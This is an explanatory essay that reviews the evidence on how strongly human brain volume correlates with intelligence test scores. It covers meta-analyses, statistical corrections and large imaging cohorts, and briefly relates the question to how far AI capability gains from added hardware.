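# The correlation between brain volume and intelligence in humans, and what it says about returns to brain size

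## The question and the measures behind it

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, a weak correlation that researchers have found repeatedly. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The size of the correlation is much better established than its implications for the value of a larger brain.

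If people with noticeably bigger brains score barely higher on tests, then on one reading extra brain tissue adds little intelligence, and most of the difference between the very able and everyone else must come from something other than size. Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?* quotes a scientist who had a similar but broader suspicion about mammals and birds, that adding brain cells eventually runs into "a law of diminishing returns".

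On the other reading, the correlation is small because healthy adult brains are all nearly the same size. Small differences in size can make only small differences in score, which are easily hidden by the other causes of variation in scores, and a sample without double-sized brains cannot show what doubling would do. Carl, a commenter on the economics website Econlib (2013), similarly noted that ten times the usual number of neurons would be far outside the range observed in people.

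The answer matters for machine intelligence because machines are free of a biological limit on brain size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that large heads make childbirth difficult, and that this alone could have kept evolution from producing triple-sized heads even if they would have brought enormous intelligence. AI developers can add hardware for as long as they can pay for it, so how much ability extra size adds bears on how far machines might surpass people, and how fast. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) approaches the same puzzle through scaling laws, the regularities by which AI models improve as developers enlarge them. These laws suggest that a brain would have to be much larger to be noticeably better, yet people appear to differ greatly in ability while their brains differ little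 in size.

### From skulls to scanners

Anatomists asked whether brain size was related to talent long before anyone could measure either well. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, researchers in Europe and Russia began collecting and studying the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s, but learned little about talent from them. One of the best-known brains was that of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. When he died in 1855, Rudolf Wagner, who led brain research at Göttingen, persuaded the family to donate the brain, which weighed 1,492 grams (Goriely 2024, *The Big Brain*). Goriely compares this with autopsy records of 2,773 men, whose brains averaged 1,390 grams, and finds that Gauss's brain was heavier than about 80 percent of them.

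Other investigators measured the heads of living people. Francis Galton multiplied the length, breadth and height of the heads of more than 1,000 Cambridge undergraduates and found that the men who took high honours had heads 2 to 5 percent larger. When Karl Pearson reworked Galton's figures in 1906, he got a correlation of only 0.11.

This work has an ugly history. Galton also invented the word "eugenics", and nineteenth-century writers used skull measurements to rank races, social classes and the sexes, and presented the ranking as a fact of nature. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked both that tradition and the link between brain size and intelligence. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, note that later critics thought him wrong about the link. But a link among individuals does not justify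 ranking groups, even where the groups differ in average brain size. In the Dunedin study, which has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since their births in 1972 and 1973, Goriely finds that the men's brains are on average about 140 cubic centimetres larger than the women's, while both sexes have a mean IQ of about 100.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) improved the evidence by letting researchers measure the brain of a living, healthy person and test the same person's abilities. Before MRI, according to Pietschnig and colleagues, researchers used head measurements to estimate brain size and often used school achievement to estimate intelligence. The first intelligence tests, in the early 1900s, improved only the estimates of intelligence. The first MRI study of this kind, on healthy men, found a correlation of 0.51, and most later studies have found much lower correlations.

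### Measuring the brain

Head circumference is the cheapest measure and the crudest, since it includes scalp and bone as well as brain. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, cite a review that put the correlation between external head measures and intelligence at about 0.19. That is not far below the correlation from brain scans, so external measures are evidently more useful than their crudeness suggests.

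Intracranial volume is the volume inside the skull, including the brain and the fluid around it. It stays nearly constant through adult life, whereas brain tissue shrinks with age, so a seventy-year-old's intracranial volume reflects the brain's earlier size more than its current size.

Brain volume, strictly defined, is the volume of the tissue alone, in cubic centimetres. A scanner produces a three-dimensional image made of cubes, about a millimetre on a side in the better studies. Software then sorts the image into grey matter (mostly the bodies of nerve cells), white matter (mostly the fibres that connect them) and fluid, and adds up the volumes of grey and white matter. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition for scans from UK Biobank, a very large British health study.

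Studies differ in what they count as brain volume, though. Jansen and colleagues used scans from the same study but included the fluid in the ventricles, the brain's inner cavities. They pooled their results with intracranial volumes and head circumferences that other groups had collected. Pietschnig and colleagues accepted either tissue volume or intracranial volume, and used tissue volume when a study reported both. The choice probably matters little for young, healthy adults, but it matters more for older samples because some of the variation in tissue volume reflects how much tissue each person has lost.

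Healthy adults do not differ enormously in brain volume, whichever measure is used. In UK Biobank data, Cox and colleagues report a mean of about 1,168 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 111. When a quantity follows a bell curve, roughly two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two, so about two thirds of these brains measured between 1,057 and 1,279 cubic centimetres. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 9.5 percent. In an MRI study of 46 adults cited by the neuroscientist Christof Koch in Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* (2016), the smallest brain was 975 cubic centimetres and the largest was 1,499, about 50 percent larger. Nobody has a brain of twice the average volume, which would be more than ten standard deviations above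 the mean in the UK Biobank data.

### Measuring intelligence

An IQ is a test score on a scale that test makers adjust so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84 percent of people. The scale measures standing relative to others, so an IQ of 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2 percent but does not mean the person has 30 percent more of anything than someone at 100. This complicates any attempt to say how much intelligence a given amount of brain volume adds.

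The scores rest on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Spearman called what the tests have in common *g*, for general intelligence. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor, and found one in every data set. According to Deary and colleagues' summary of his results, the general factor accounted for around 40 percent of the differences in people's performance, with the rest due to narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills particular to each test, and error.

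To estimate *g*, researchers give people several different tests and compute the weighted combination of scores that best captures what the tests share. Cox and colleagues used four short tests: completing patterns, matching symbols to digits, verbal and numerical reasoning, and connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. Their general factor accounted for a third of the variation in the scores. An IQ score from a long and varied test comes close to measuring *g*, closer than a score from a two-minute reasoning quiz. A poorer measure of intelligence usually correlates more weakly with other variables, including brain volume.

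Intelligence tests give consistent results. Deary and colleagues report that *g* factors from two different sets of tests rank people in much the same way, and that scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. They also say that nobody knows what produces *g*, and that intelligence tests leave out many of the ways in which people differ.

### Correlation, slope and returns to size

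The table shows five invented people whose brain volumes average 1,200 cubic centimetres and whose IQs average 100. The last column gives each person's predicted IQ from the line of best fit, which is the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual IQs.

| Person | Brain volume (cubic cm) | IQ | IQ on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 98 |
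| B | 1,100 | 90 | 99 |
| C | 1,200 | 105 | 100 |
| D | 1,300 | 110 | 101 |
| E | 1,400 | 95 | 102 |

The line rises, but the scores scatter widely around it, and the person with the largest brain has a below-average IQ. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each person's difference from the mean volume by their difference from the mean IQ, then add the five products to get 1,000. With volumes and scores this spread out, the largest possible total is 5,000, which would require every point to fall exactly on a rising line. The correlation, written *r*, is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.2. It would have been negative if scores had fallen as volume rose.

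Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the same table shows where "variance explained" comes from. The squared distances of the actual IQs from 100 are 0, 100, 25, 100 and 25, which add up to 250. For the IQs on the line they are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. The line therefore accounts for 10/250, or 4 percent, of the variance. In any straight-line fit, this share equals the correlation squared, here 0.2 squared. With a correlation of 0.24, the share is 0.0576, so about 6 percent of the variance in IQ goes along with brain volume. Koch puts the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4 and gets 9 to 16 percent.

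"Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation. Explaining 6 percent of the variance also doesn't help much in guessing an individual's score. Without any information, a guess of 100 will typically miss by roughly the standard deviation of 15 points. Knowing the person's brain volume reduces the typical miss to about 14.6 points. Jansen and colleagues, who start from a correlation of 0.20, conclude that brain volume is not a good predictor of intelligence, and for individuals this is clearly right.

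The slope, unlike the correlation, is the number of IQ points that go with a given difference in brain volume. In the invented table it is 1 point per 100 cubic centimetres. Goriely fits the same kind of line to 857 members of the Dunedin study, scanned at about 45, and gets an IQ of 71.2 plus 0.025 for every cubic centimetre of brain. That is a slope of 2.5 points per 100 cubic centimetres, yet the correlation in the Dunedin data is also about 0.2. Two groups can have the same correlation and quite different slopes because the correlation also depends on how much the people in each group differ from one another. The correlation has no units and can't be converted into IQ points without further information.

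The third quantity, returns to size, is how much a person's cognitive ability would change if the size of their brain changed and everything else stayed the same. A slope compares different people, and those with larger brains may differ in other ways that affect ability. Yudkowsky mentions childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites, either of which could plausibly raise both brain size and test scores. The slope would then overstate the return to size. It can also understate the return, since errors in measuring brain volume flatten the line. Even a correct figure for the return near 1,200 cubic centimetres would leave the return at 2,400 unknown. Both readings of the evidence are claims about returns to size, but most studies report a correlation.

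## What the meta-analyses find

A single brain-scanning study usually gives a poor estimate of the correlation, because scans are expensive and samples are small. The first MRI study found a correlation of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women. If the true correlation were 0.24, chance alone would spread the results of 20-person studies from about -0.23 to 0.62. A meta-analysis reduces this noise by averaging many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Four meta-analyses have shaped the debate, with preferred estimates ranging from 0.24 to about 0.40.

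### Four estimates

Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis covered 37 samples with a total of 1,530 healthy people who had taken well-established intelligence tests. Gignac and Bates (2017) report in *Brain volume and intelligence* that the uncorrected average correlation was 0.29. McDaniel then adjusted for samples in which IQs varied less than they do in the population, which raised the figure to 0.33. He could do this for only 16 of the 37 samples, because the other papers left out the standard deviations he needed.

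Ten years later, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) reported a lower average correlation of 0.24 in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*. Their 88 studies covered 148 samples and more than 8,000 people. They asked other researchers for unpublished results and included patients as well as healthy people. They did not adjust for the spread of IQs.

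Gignac and Bates reanalyzed the same data. They kept only the 32 samples of healthy adults, looked up or requested the missing standard deviations, and graded each study by the quality of its intelligence test. The analysis in the published version of *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017) included 1,758 people. The adjusted correlation was 0.31 overall, 0.23 for studies with fair tests, 0.32 for those with good tests and 0.39 for those with excellent tests. Gignac and Bates concluded that the association is best described as a correlation of about 0.40.

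In 2022, Pietschnig and colleagues combined 86 studies from the 2015 analysis with 57 new ones, which gave them 454 correlations between brain volume and overall, verbal or non-verbal test scores. For overall IQ, they had 194 separate samples with more than 26,000 people in total. The average correlation was 0.23 across all these samples and 0.24 in the 123 samples of healthy people.

| Year | Samples pooled | People | Who | Adjusted for spread of IQs? | Correlation |
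|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37 | 1,530 | Healthy, all ages | Where possible | 0.33 |
| 2015 | 148 | over 8,000 | Healthy and patients | No | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 32 | 1,758 | Healthy adults | Yes | 0.31 (0.39 with excellent tests) |
| 2022 | 194 | over 26,000 | Healthy and patients | No | 0.24 in healthy samples |
| 2022 | 69 | about 9,000 | Healthy, all ages | Yes | 0.29 |

The analyses may disagree partly because they covered different people. Gignac and Bates left out patients because illness lowers some people's scores more than others', which changes how they rank. They also left out children because young brains mature at different rates, in ways that may have little to do with size. McDaniel's data seemed to support excluding children, since he found a correlation of 0.38 for men and only 0.22 for boys.

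These exclusions matter much less in the larger 2022 data set. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for both healthy adults and healthy children. Patients, whose conditions included autism, schizophrenia and brain injuries, averaged 0.21, a difference that chance could explain. Men and women had the same correlation. The choice of participants seems to explain only a small part of the gap between 0.24 and 0.40.

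### Range restriction

People who volunteer for brain scans often vary less in ability than the general population. If every volunteer had an IQ of 110, their brains would still differ in size, but no correlation could appear because their IQs would not vary. A fairly narrow spread of IQs weakens the correlation for the same reason, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

The usual correction needs two standard deviations, one for the population and one for the sample. If *u* is the first divided by the second and *r* is the observed correlation, then

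corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

In one of the studies that Gignac and Bates used, the correlation was 0.35 among 68 men, whose IQ scores had a standard deviation of 10.91 points instead of the usual 15. This makes *u* 15/10.91, or 1.375. The numerator of the correction formula is then 0.481 and the denominator is 1.053, so the corrected correlation is 0.46.

The correction can also lower a correlation. In a sample of 103 Turkish university students, test scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with 16 in the population, so the correction reduced the correlation from 0.40 to 0.36. When the correction raises a correlation, it also magnifies any chance error. In a sample of only 22 women with a standard deviation of 8.7, it raised an already implausible correlation of 0.60 to 0.79.

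Correcting samples to match the population's normal spread of IQs raises the average correlation modestly. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, whose sample sizes differ somewhat from the published ones, Gignac and Bates report that the overall average rose from 0.27 to 0.30. In the 2022 data, the average for healthy people rose from 0.24 to 0.29, but only 69 of the 123 samples had the information needed for the correction, so some of that rise may come from dropping the others. The correction doesn't address the narrow range of human brain sizes, which is a separate problem.

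### Short tests and poor tests

Measurement error also lowers a correlation, an effect known as attenuation. People who take an intelligence test twice rarely get the same score both times, because tiredness, guessing and luck affect the result. The correlation between people's first and second scores is one measure of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, about 70 percent of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest is noise that should not correlate with brain volume.

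To estimate what the correlation would be with error-free test scores, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. An observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.29 if the reliability is assumed to be 0.7 (0.24/0.837), but only 0.25 for a long test with a reliability of 0.95. This correction alone would raise 0.24 to 0.40 only if the reliability were 0.36, well below that of standard intelligence tests.

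None of the four meta-analyses makes this correction. Gignac and Bates wanted to, but only one of their 32 samples had any information about the reliability of its scores, so they graded the tests instead. Their grades reflect how well a test measures *g*, which reliability does not. A test can give very consistent scores and still measure *g* poorly because it draws on only one kind of ability. Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, can take 45 minutes, yet its scores correlate with *g* at only 0.68.

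Gignac and Bates rated a study as excellent if it used at least nine tests covering three or more kinds of ability and took 40 minutes or more. Good studies used two to eight tests and took 20 to 39 minutes. Fair studies used one or two tests and took 10 to 19 minutes. They also put Raven's in the fair group because it is a single test of a single ability. They admit that the boundaries are a matter of judgement.

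The size of these differences is reasonable. If brain volume correlates with *g* at 0.40 and is related to Raven's scores only through *g*, its correlation with Raven's would be 0.40 times 0.68 (the correlation between Raven's and *g*), or 0.27. The fair studies, most of which used Raven's or a similar test, averaged 0.23.

The 2022 data support part of this argument. In healthy samples, Pietschnig and colleagues found average correlations of 0.33 for fair tests, 0.19 for good ones and 0.31 for excellent ones, so the correlation no longer rose steadily from fair to excellent. But the fair group had only seven samples, and its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.47. The difference between good and excellent tests is better supported, with about 50 samples in each group.

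Sample size is another possible explanation for this difference. The samples with excellent tests had 66 people on average and those with good tests had 381, and small studies tend to report higher correlations regardless of the test. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore ran a regression that held constant the year of publication and whether the result had been published. The correlation was still about 0.06 higher with excellent tests, roughly half the raw difference between good and excellent tests. This suggests that better measurement does raise the correlation, but by less than Gignac and Bates thought.

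Three samples from a 2019 study by Elliott and colleagues, included in the 2022 meta-analysis, show the same pattern. Among 596 people with an average age of 45 who took the WAIS-IV, a long, standard test battery, the correlation was 0.35. In two groups of young adults who took shorter tests, it was 0.12 and 0.16. The groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Selective reporting

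Researchers who find a strong correlation have more reason to publish it than researchers who find nothing, so an average of published results will be too high. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues could check for this publication bias directly in 2015 because they had also collected unpublished results. Their 53 published correlations averaged 0.30 and their 67 unpublished ones averaged 0.17.

Small samples make the bias from selective publication worse. In a study of 40 people, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, which by convention means that a result so far from zero would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no relation. If the true correlation is 0.24, every 40-person study that finds a significant positive correlation overstates it. When researchers publish mainly their significant results, the early literature will therefore contain many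 overestimates, and the average reported correlation will fall as larger studies are published.

Pietschnig and colleagues found that the correlation between brain volume and IQ reported for healthy samples has fallen by about 0.05 a decade. The decline remained when they held test quality constant, so it probably wasn't caused by later studies using worse tests. In one of the larger recent samples, of 1,319 young adults, the correlation was only 0.07, but in the very large UK Biobank samples it was close to the overall average.

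The 2017 and 2022 papers seem to contradict each other on publication bias. Gignac and Bates looked for it with the p-curve and found none. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no relation, and results with p-values below 0.05 count as significant. The p-curve is the distribution of p-values among significant results. If no relation exists, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If researchers have tried one analysis after another until a result was significant, which is called p-hacking, the p-values should bunch just below 0.05. A real relation produces many very small p-values.

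Of the 19 significant correlations in Gignac and Bates's data, 14 had p-values below 0.025 and five had p-values between 0.025 and 0.05. If there were no real relation, a split at least this skewed toward small values would occur only about 3 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the association exists and that p-hacking did not create it. But a p-curve includes only significant results, so it cannot show how many non-significant ones researchers left unpublished. Pietschnig and colleagues also found no p-hacking when they drew a p-curve from their larger data set.

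The evidence of bias came from comparing small studies with large ones. Results from small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If low correlations from small studies are missing, the scatter will be lopsided. Egger's regression, a standard test for this, found that it clearly was. Another method, trim-and-fill, estimated that 20 studies would have to be added to make the scatter even, and adding them lowered the average correlation in the published studies from 0.25 to 0.21. A third method put the number of missing studies at 44 and the average at 0.20.

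These methods have the opposite weakness to the p-curve. They can show that small studies have higher correlations, but not why. The samples with the best tests were also small, so better measurement may explain some of the lopsidedness. Other checks in the same paper were less worrying. In healthy samples, published correlations averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, a difference that on its own could be due to chance.

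*Brain volume and intelligence* reports two more tests, which also found no bias. Pietschnig and colleagues reply that these tests, like the p-curve, are poor at detecting a surplus of high correlations in small studies. They add that Gignac and Bates included unpublished results in the data, which would tend to hide a bias in the published ones.

The figure of 0.24 may also include a slight underestimate. For 30 of the 454 correlations, the original paper reported only that the result was not significant, and its authors did not supply a number when asked. Pietschnig and colleagues followed the usual practice and entered these correlations as zero, although some were probably positive. Overall, selective reporting seems to have inflated the average by a few hundredths, which matters when choosing between 0.24 and 0.40 but is too little to cast doubt on the association itself.

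### Running every reasonable analysis

By 2022 it was clear that the estimated correlation depended on which studies researchers included and how they combined them, and that they could defend several sets of choices. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis with each set. Pietschnig and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a well-known paper that claimed hurricanes with female names kill more people. Other researchers later identified 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the same data, and only 37 supported the claim.

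For brain volume, the procedure begins with choosing which studies to include. An analyst can include adults, children or both, and healthy people, patients or both. The analyst can also use only the studies with excellent tests, only those with fair or good tests, or all of them. These three choices, with three options each, give 27 possible sets of studies.

Pietschnig and colleagues used the correlations in four forms, including raw and corrected for range restriction. They also used four methods of averaging, which differ mainly in how much weight each study gets. That makes 16 ways to analyse each of the 27 sets, or 432 analyses in all. They then ordered the results from lowest to highest.

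The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s. The lowest and highest were also the least precise because they came from few people. The 0.37 came from healthy children and adolescents who took excellent tests, with a correction for range restriction. The same analysis gave 0.34 when adults were included. Gignac and Bates had used nearly the same criteria to get 0.39, so adding the newer studies lowered their preferred estimate.

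In a second exercise, Pietschnig and colleagues averaged random subsets of the 123 healthy samples, without requiring the choices to be reasonable. There are about 10³⁷ possible subsets, far too many to try, so they drew 100,000. Half of the averages fell between 0.24 and 0.26, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. The overall figure hardly changes when studies drop out at random, so a handful of unusual studies can't be responsible for it.

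Pietschnig and colleagues also use these distributions to argue that 0.40 is an extreme value, which is less convincing. A random subset contains about the same mixture of good and bad tests as the whole collection, so it will give about the same average. Likewise, a third of the 432 analyses use only patients, and three quarters use correlations not corrected for range restriction. If Gignac and Bates are right that both choices are mistakes, the number of analyses that make them is not evidence against 0.40. The better argument against 0.40 is that Gignac and Bates's own rules gave only 0.34 once there were more data.

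### The case for 0.24 and the case for 0.40

Some of the dispute arises because the two sides are answering different questions. The correlation of 0.24 is between brain volume and test scores as researchers measure them, in the people they scan. It rests on by far the most data and better predicts what the next study will find. Pietschnig and colleagues regard even this estimate as an upper limit because of selective reporting.

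The 0.40 is an estimate of what the correlation between brain volume and *g* would be in the general population if both were measured without error. Gignac and Bates started from their correlation of 0.39 for excellent tests and raised it slightly, reasoning that uncorrected errors in the scores must still be lowering it. Errors in measuring brain volume would lower it further, since scanners and software differ in quality.

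The correlation with *g* is more relevant to returns to brain size, because noise in a short test has no bearing on what extra brain tissue does. But 0.40 is probably too high. Correcting the 0.34 obtained with their rules in 2022 for a reliability of 0.95 gives 0.35, and correcting for selective reporting would lower it again. A correlation slightly above 0.30 seems a fair guess, which would mean that brain volume is associated with about 10 percent of the variance in *g*.

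Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues warned in 2015 against treating brain size as an "isomorphic proxy" for differences in human intelligence, meaning a stand-in that matches them one for one. They considered it unjustified, though tempting, to read the correlation as an explanation of human evolution or differences between species.

In *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*, a University of Vienna press release about the same work, Jakob Pietschnig gives two reasons to think that the brain's structure matters more than its size. One is that men have larger brains than women on average but do not differ from them in average IQ, as in the Dunedin study. The other is that people with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows unusually large, tend to score below average. The comparison of the sexes is the stronger reason because it concerns healthy people. Megalencephaly is a growth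 disorder, and whatever enlarges the brain may also damage it, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a larger healthy brain would do.

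## What the large imaging cohorts find

A single study that scans thousands of people avoids several problems that make the meta-analyses hard to interpret. The largest is UK Biobank, which recruited 502,617 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and aims to scan 100,000 of them. Its scanning centres use identical machines and procedures, so differences between scanners add little noise. The large sample also makes the result much less subject to chance. If the true correlation is 0.24, a sample of 10,000 people will usually give a figure between 0.22 and 0.26.

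Researchers who use such a cohort can also preregister their analysis by filing a public plan before they run it, which commits them to one of the many defensible ways of analysing the data. A result from more than 10,000 brains is worth publishing whatever it is, so researchers have little reason to report selectively.

These cohorts also have weaknesses that scanning more people does not fix. Testing hundreds of thousands of people is expensive, so the tests are short. The volunteers are middle-aged or older, and some of their brains have already shrunk. They are also better off than the average Briton, and researchers often exclude people with brain diseases.

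### A two-minute test in 13,608 people

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) analysed 13,608 UK Biobank members in their preregistered study *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, about 70 percent more people than all earlier studies of the question combined. They counted grey matter, white matter and fluid as brain volume. Their main measure of ability was UK Biobank's "fluid intelligence" test, in which people answer as many of 13 verbal and numerical questions as they can in two minutes. The test's reliability is only 0.60 to 0.69, so they averaged the scores of anyone who had taken it more than once.

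The main analysis held sex, age, height and ancestry constant. Taller people tend to have larger brains and to score slightly higher on cognitive tests, so height could produce part of the correlation. Ancestry could do the same if people from one part of Europe had slightly larger brains and happened to live near better schools. To adjust for ancestry, the researchers used 40 summary measures of each person's genetic data, which roughly track where their ancestors lived.

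With these controls, a difference of one standard deviation in brain volume went with a difference of 0.19 standard deviations in test score (margin of error 0.17 to 0.22). Nave and colleagues report this standardized coefficient as a correlation, which it would equal without any controls. The raw correlation was 0.20, so the controls hardly changed the result, although they cannot establish that brain size is a cause. In a check on 12,822 people, the researchers replaced the genetic measures with place of birth and an index of neighbourhood deprivation, their measure of socioeconomic status, and again got 0.19. Correcting for the test's unreliability raised the figure to as much as 0.25, close to the pooled estimate of 0.24.

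Brain volume explained about 2.1 percent of the variance in test scores beyond what the controls explained. This is less than the 3.6 percent that comes from squaring 0.19, because the controls also account for much of the variation in brain volume. Sex alone correlates with brain volume at 0.62 in these data and accounts for about 38 percent of its variance. Only differences in volume among people with the same values on the controls, such as sex and height, can add to the variance explained.

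An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume went with an extra 0.14 standard deviations on the test (0.13 in the paper's table of results), or about 2 points on an IQ scale. With UK Biobank's own measure of volume, which leaves out the cerebrospinal fluid, the figure was 0.17.

Grey matter contributed most. With all three components in the same model, the standardized coefficients were 0.13 for grey matter, 0.06 for white matter and 0.05 for fluid. Fluid volume can help predict intelligence because, if two people have the same amount of brain tissue, the one with more fluid has the larger skull and probably had the larger brain when young.

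Brain volume had a coefficient of 0.12 for years of education and explained 0.9 percent of the variance. An extra 100 cubic centimetres went with about 0.4 more years of schooling. The paper's abstract describes this relationship too as driven mainly by grey matter, but its results don't show that, since the coefficient was 0.06 for grey matter and 0.07 for fluid.

Nave and colleagues also noticed that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with very small or very large brains. A flattening at the top would matter a lot for returns to size. But few people have such brains, so the data provide little evidence about them. Measurement error could also flatten both ends of the curve, because an extreme measurement is more likely than an average one to contain a large error.

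### How much brains vary

The best figures for the spread of brain volume still come from Cox and colleagues, who report a mean of 1,168 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation (SD) of 111 in 20,327 people. Grey matter averaged 617 cubic centimetres (SD 55), and healthy-looking white matter averaged 546 (SD 62).

Those figures combine men and women. Cox and colleagues cite a difference of about 1.41 standard deviations between the sexes in brain volume. If those are standard deviations within each sex, and the spread is the same in both, the combined figures imply that women average about 1,106 cubic centimetres and men about 1,234, each with a standard deviation of about 91. By these estimates, the standard deviation is about 8 percent of the average for women and 7 percent for men, compared with 9.5 percent for the whole sample.

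Nave and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.16 among women and 0.15 among men, both lower than the 0.19 for the whole sample. The coefficients are lower because brain volume varies less within each sex, so one standard deviation is a smaller amount of brain. Multiplying 0.19 by the ratio of the standard deviations, 91/111, gives 0.16. The relationship is about as strong within each sex, with slopes of 0.13 standard deviations per 100 cubic centimetres for women and 0.11 for men, close to the slope for the whole sample.

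Whether the relationship differs between men and women is less certain. Cox and colleagues estimated it at 0.26 in women and 0.21 in men, a difference that was not statistically significant. But *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a significant difference in UK Biobank, where samples are large enough that even a small difference can be significant.

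### Four tests instead of one

Cox and colleagues had a better measure of intelligence because they could combine the two-minute reasoning test with three new tests that UK Biobank had added to the scanning visit. Their sample included 18,426 people with a scan and at least one test score, 8,092 of whom had complete data. This study was also preregistered. With age and sex held constant, brain volume correlated with *g* at 0.276, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.30. Members of the same team had earlier found a correlation of 0.177 using the two-minute test alone.

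The estimate rose because Cox and colleagues measured *g* with a latent variable model, which estimates what the tests have in common. The model relates brain volume directly to that common part, so skills particular to one test and random errors don't lower the correlation.

The increase is about as large as one would expect. In their model, the two-minute test correlates with *g* at 0.59. If brain volume is related to the test only through *g*, the two should correlate at 0.276 times 0.59, or 0.16, which is close to the 0.177 the team had found. Even an ordinary average of the four scores would correlate with *g* at only about 0.8, and so with brain volume at about 0.22.

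Combining tests doesn't help much if the tests are poor. Nave and colleagues had also estimated *g* from the two-minute test and three others available at the time, and found a correlation with brain volume of only 0.18 to 0.21. One of the three was a visual memory test with a reliability of about 0.21. Another measured reaction time, which was almost unrelated to brain volume. Without the two-minute test, the correlation fell to 0.10.

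The newer tests have weaknesses too. Cox and colleagues predicted in their plan that the general factor would account for at least 40 percent of the variance in scores, but it accounted for 32 percent with age and sex held constant. The test most closely related to *g* was the timed one with alternating numbers and letters, which psychologists don't usually class as an intelligence test. This version of *g* may therefore depend more on mental speed than a full IQ test does.

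### Older brains and younger ones

If the people who lose the most brain tissue with age also decline the most in ability, part of the correlation in an older sample comes from ageing. Controlling for age doesn't remove this part, because people of the same age have lost different amounts of tissue.

Ageing seems to make only a modest difference to the correlation with total volume. When Cox and colleagues split their sample at about age 63, the estimates were 0.29 for the younger half and 0.31 for the older half, which is weak evidence of any difference. In the oldest quarter of Nave and colleagues' sample, the coefficient was 0.15, if anything lower than at younger ages. The estimate is higher in the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of Scots born that year. *Beyond a bigger brain* examined 672 of them at about age 73. According to Cox and colleagues, brain volume alone accounted for about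 12 percent of the variance in *g* in that study, which implies a correlation of about 0.35.

Measures of the brain's condition, such as damage to white matter, seem to matter more in old age. Together with grey and white matter volumes, they explained 5.4 percent of the variance in *g* in the younger half of the sample and 13.6 percent in the older half. But total volume alone had explained 8.2 percent in the younger half. Since grey and white matter make up total volume, the larger set of measures should have explained at least as much. This discrepancy makes the size of the increase with age doubtful, though the increase itself may be real.

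*Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance* (Ament, Deajon‐Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for somewhat younger people. It uses data from CARDIA, a study that recruited 5,115 Black and White Americans aged 18 to 30 in the mid-1980s and has followed their health since. Among 646 members with an average age of 55, the standardized coefficient between brain volume and a combined score on three tests of speed, attention and memory was 0.12, after adjusting for age, race, sex, place of recruitment and years of education.

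Ament and colleagues divided each person's brain volume by the volume of the skull, so this figure does not estimate the effect of having a large brain. Someone with 1,100 cubic centimetres of brain in a skull of 1,375 gets the same value, 80 percent, as someone with 1,280 in a skull of 1,600. Because differences in head size cancel out, the ratio largely reflects how much tissue each person has lost, although differences in early development may also contribute. Holding education constant probably also lowers the figure, since education is related to test scores. The result suggests that brain volume relative to skull volume is related to test performance even in people in their mid-fifties.

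Studying children and young adults largely avoids the effects of brain shrinkage. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) recruited more than 10,000 American children aged 9 and 10 at 21 sites. It tried to match the social make-up of the country, which also reduces the problem of unusual volunteers. *Education and Income Show Heterogeneous Relationships to Lifespan Brain and Cognitive Differences* included 9,049 ABCD children with scans in a study of social background, brain structure and ability. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the correlation was the same in children as in adults. It should be much lower in children if the adult correlation comes mainly from shrinkage. Results for young adults are less consistent, with low correlations in some recent samples.

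### A wider cortex or a thicker one

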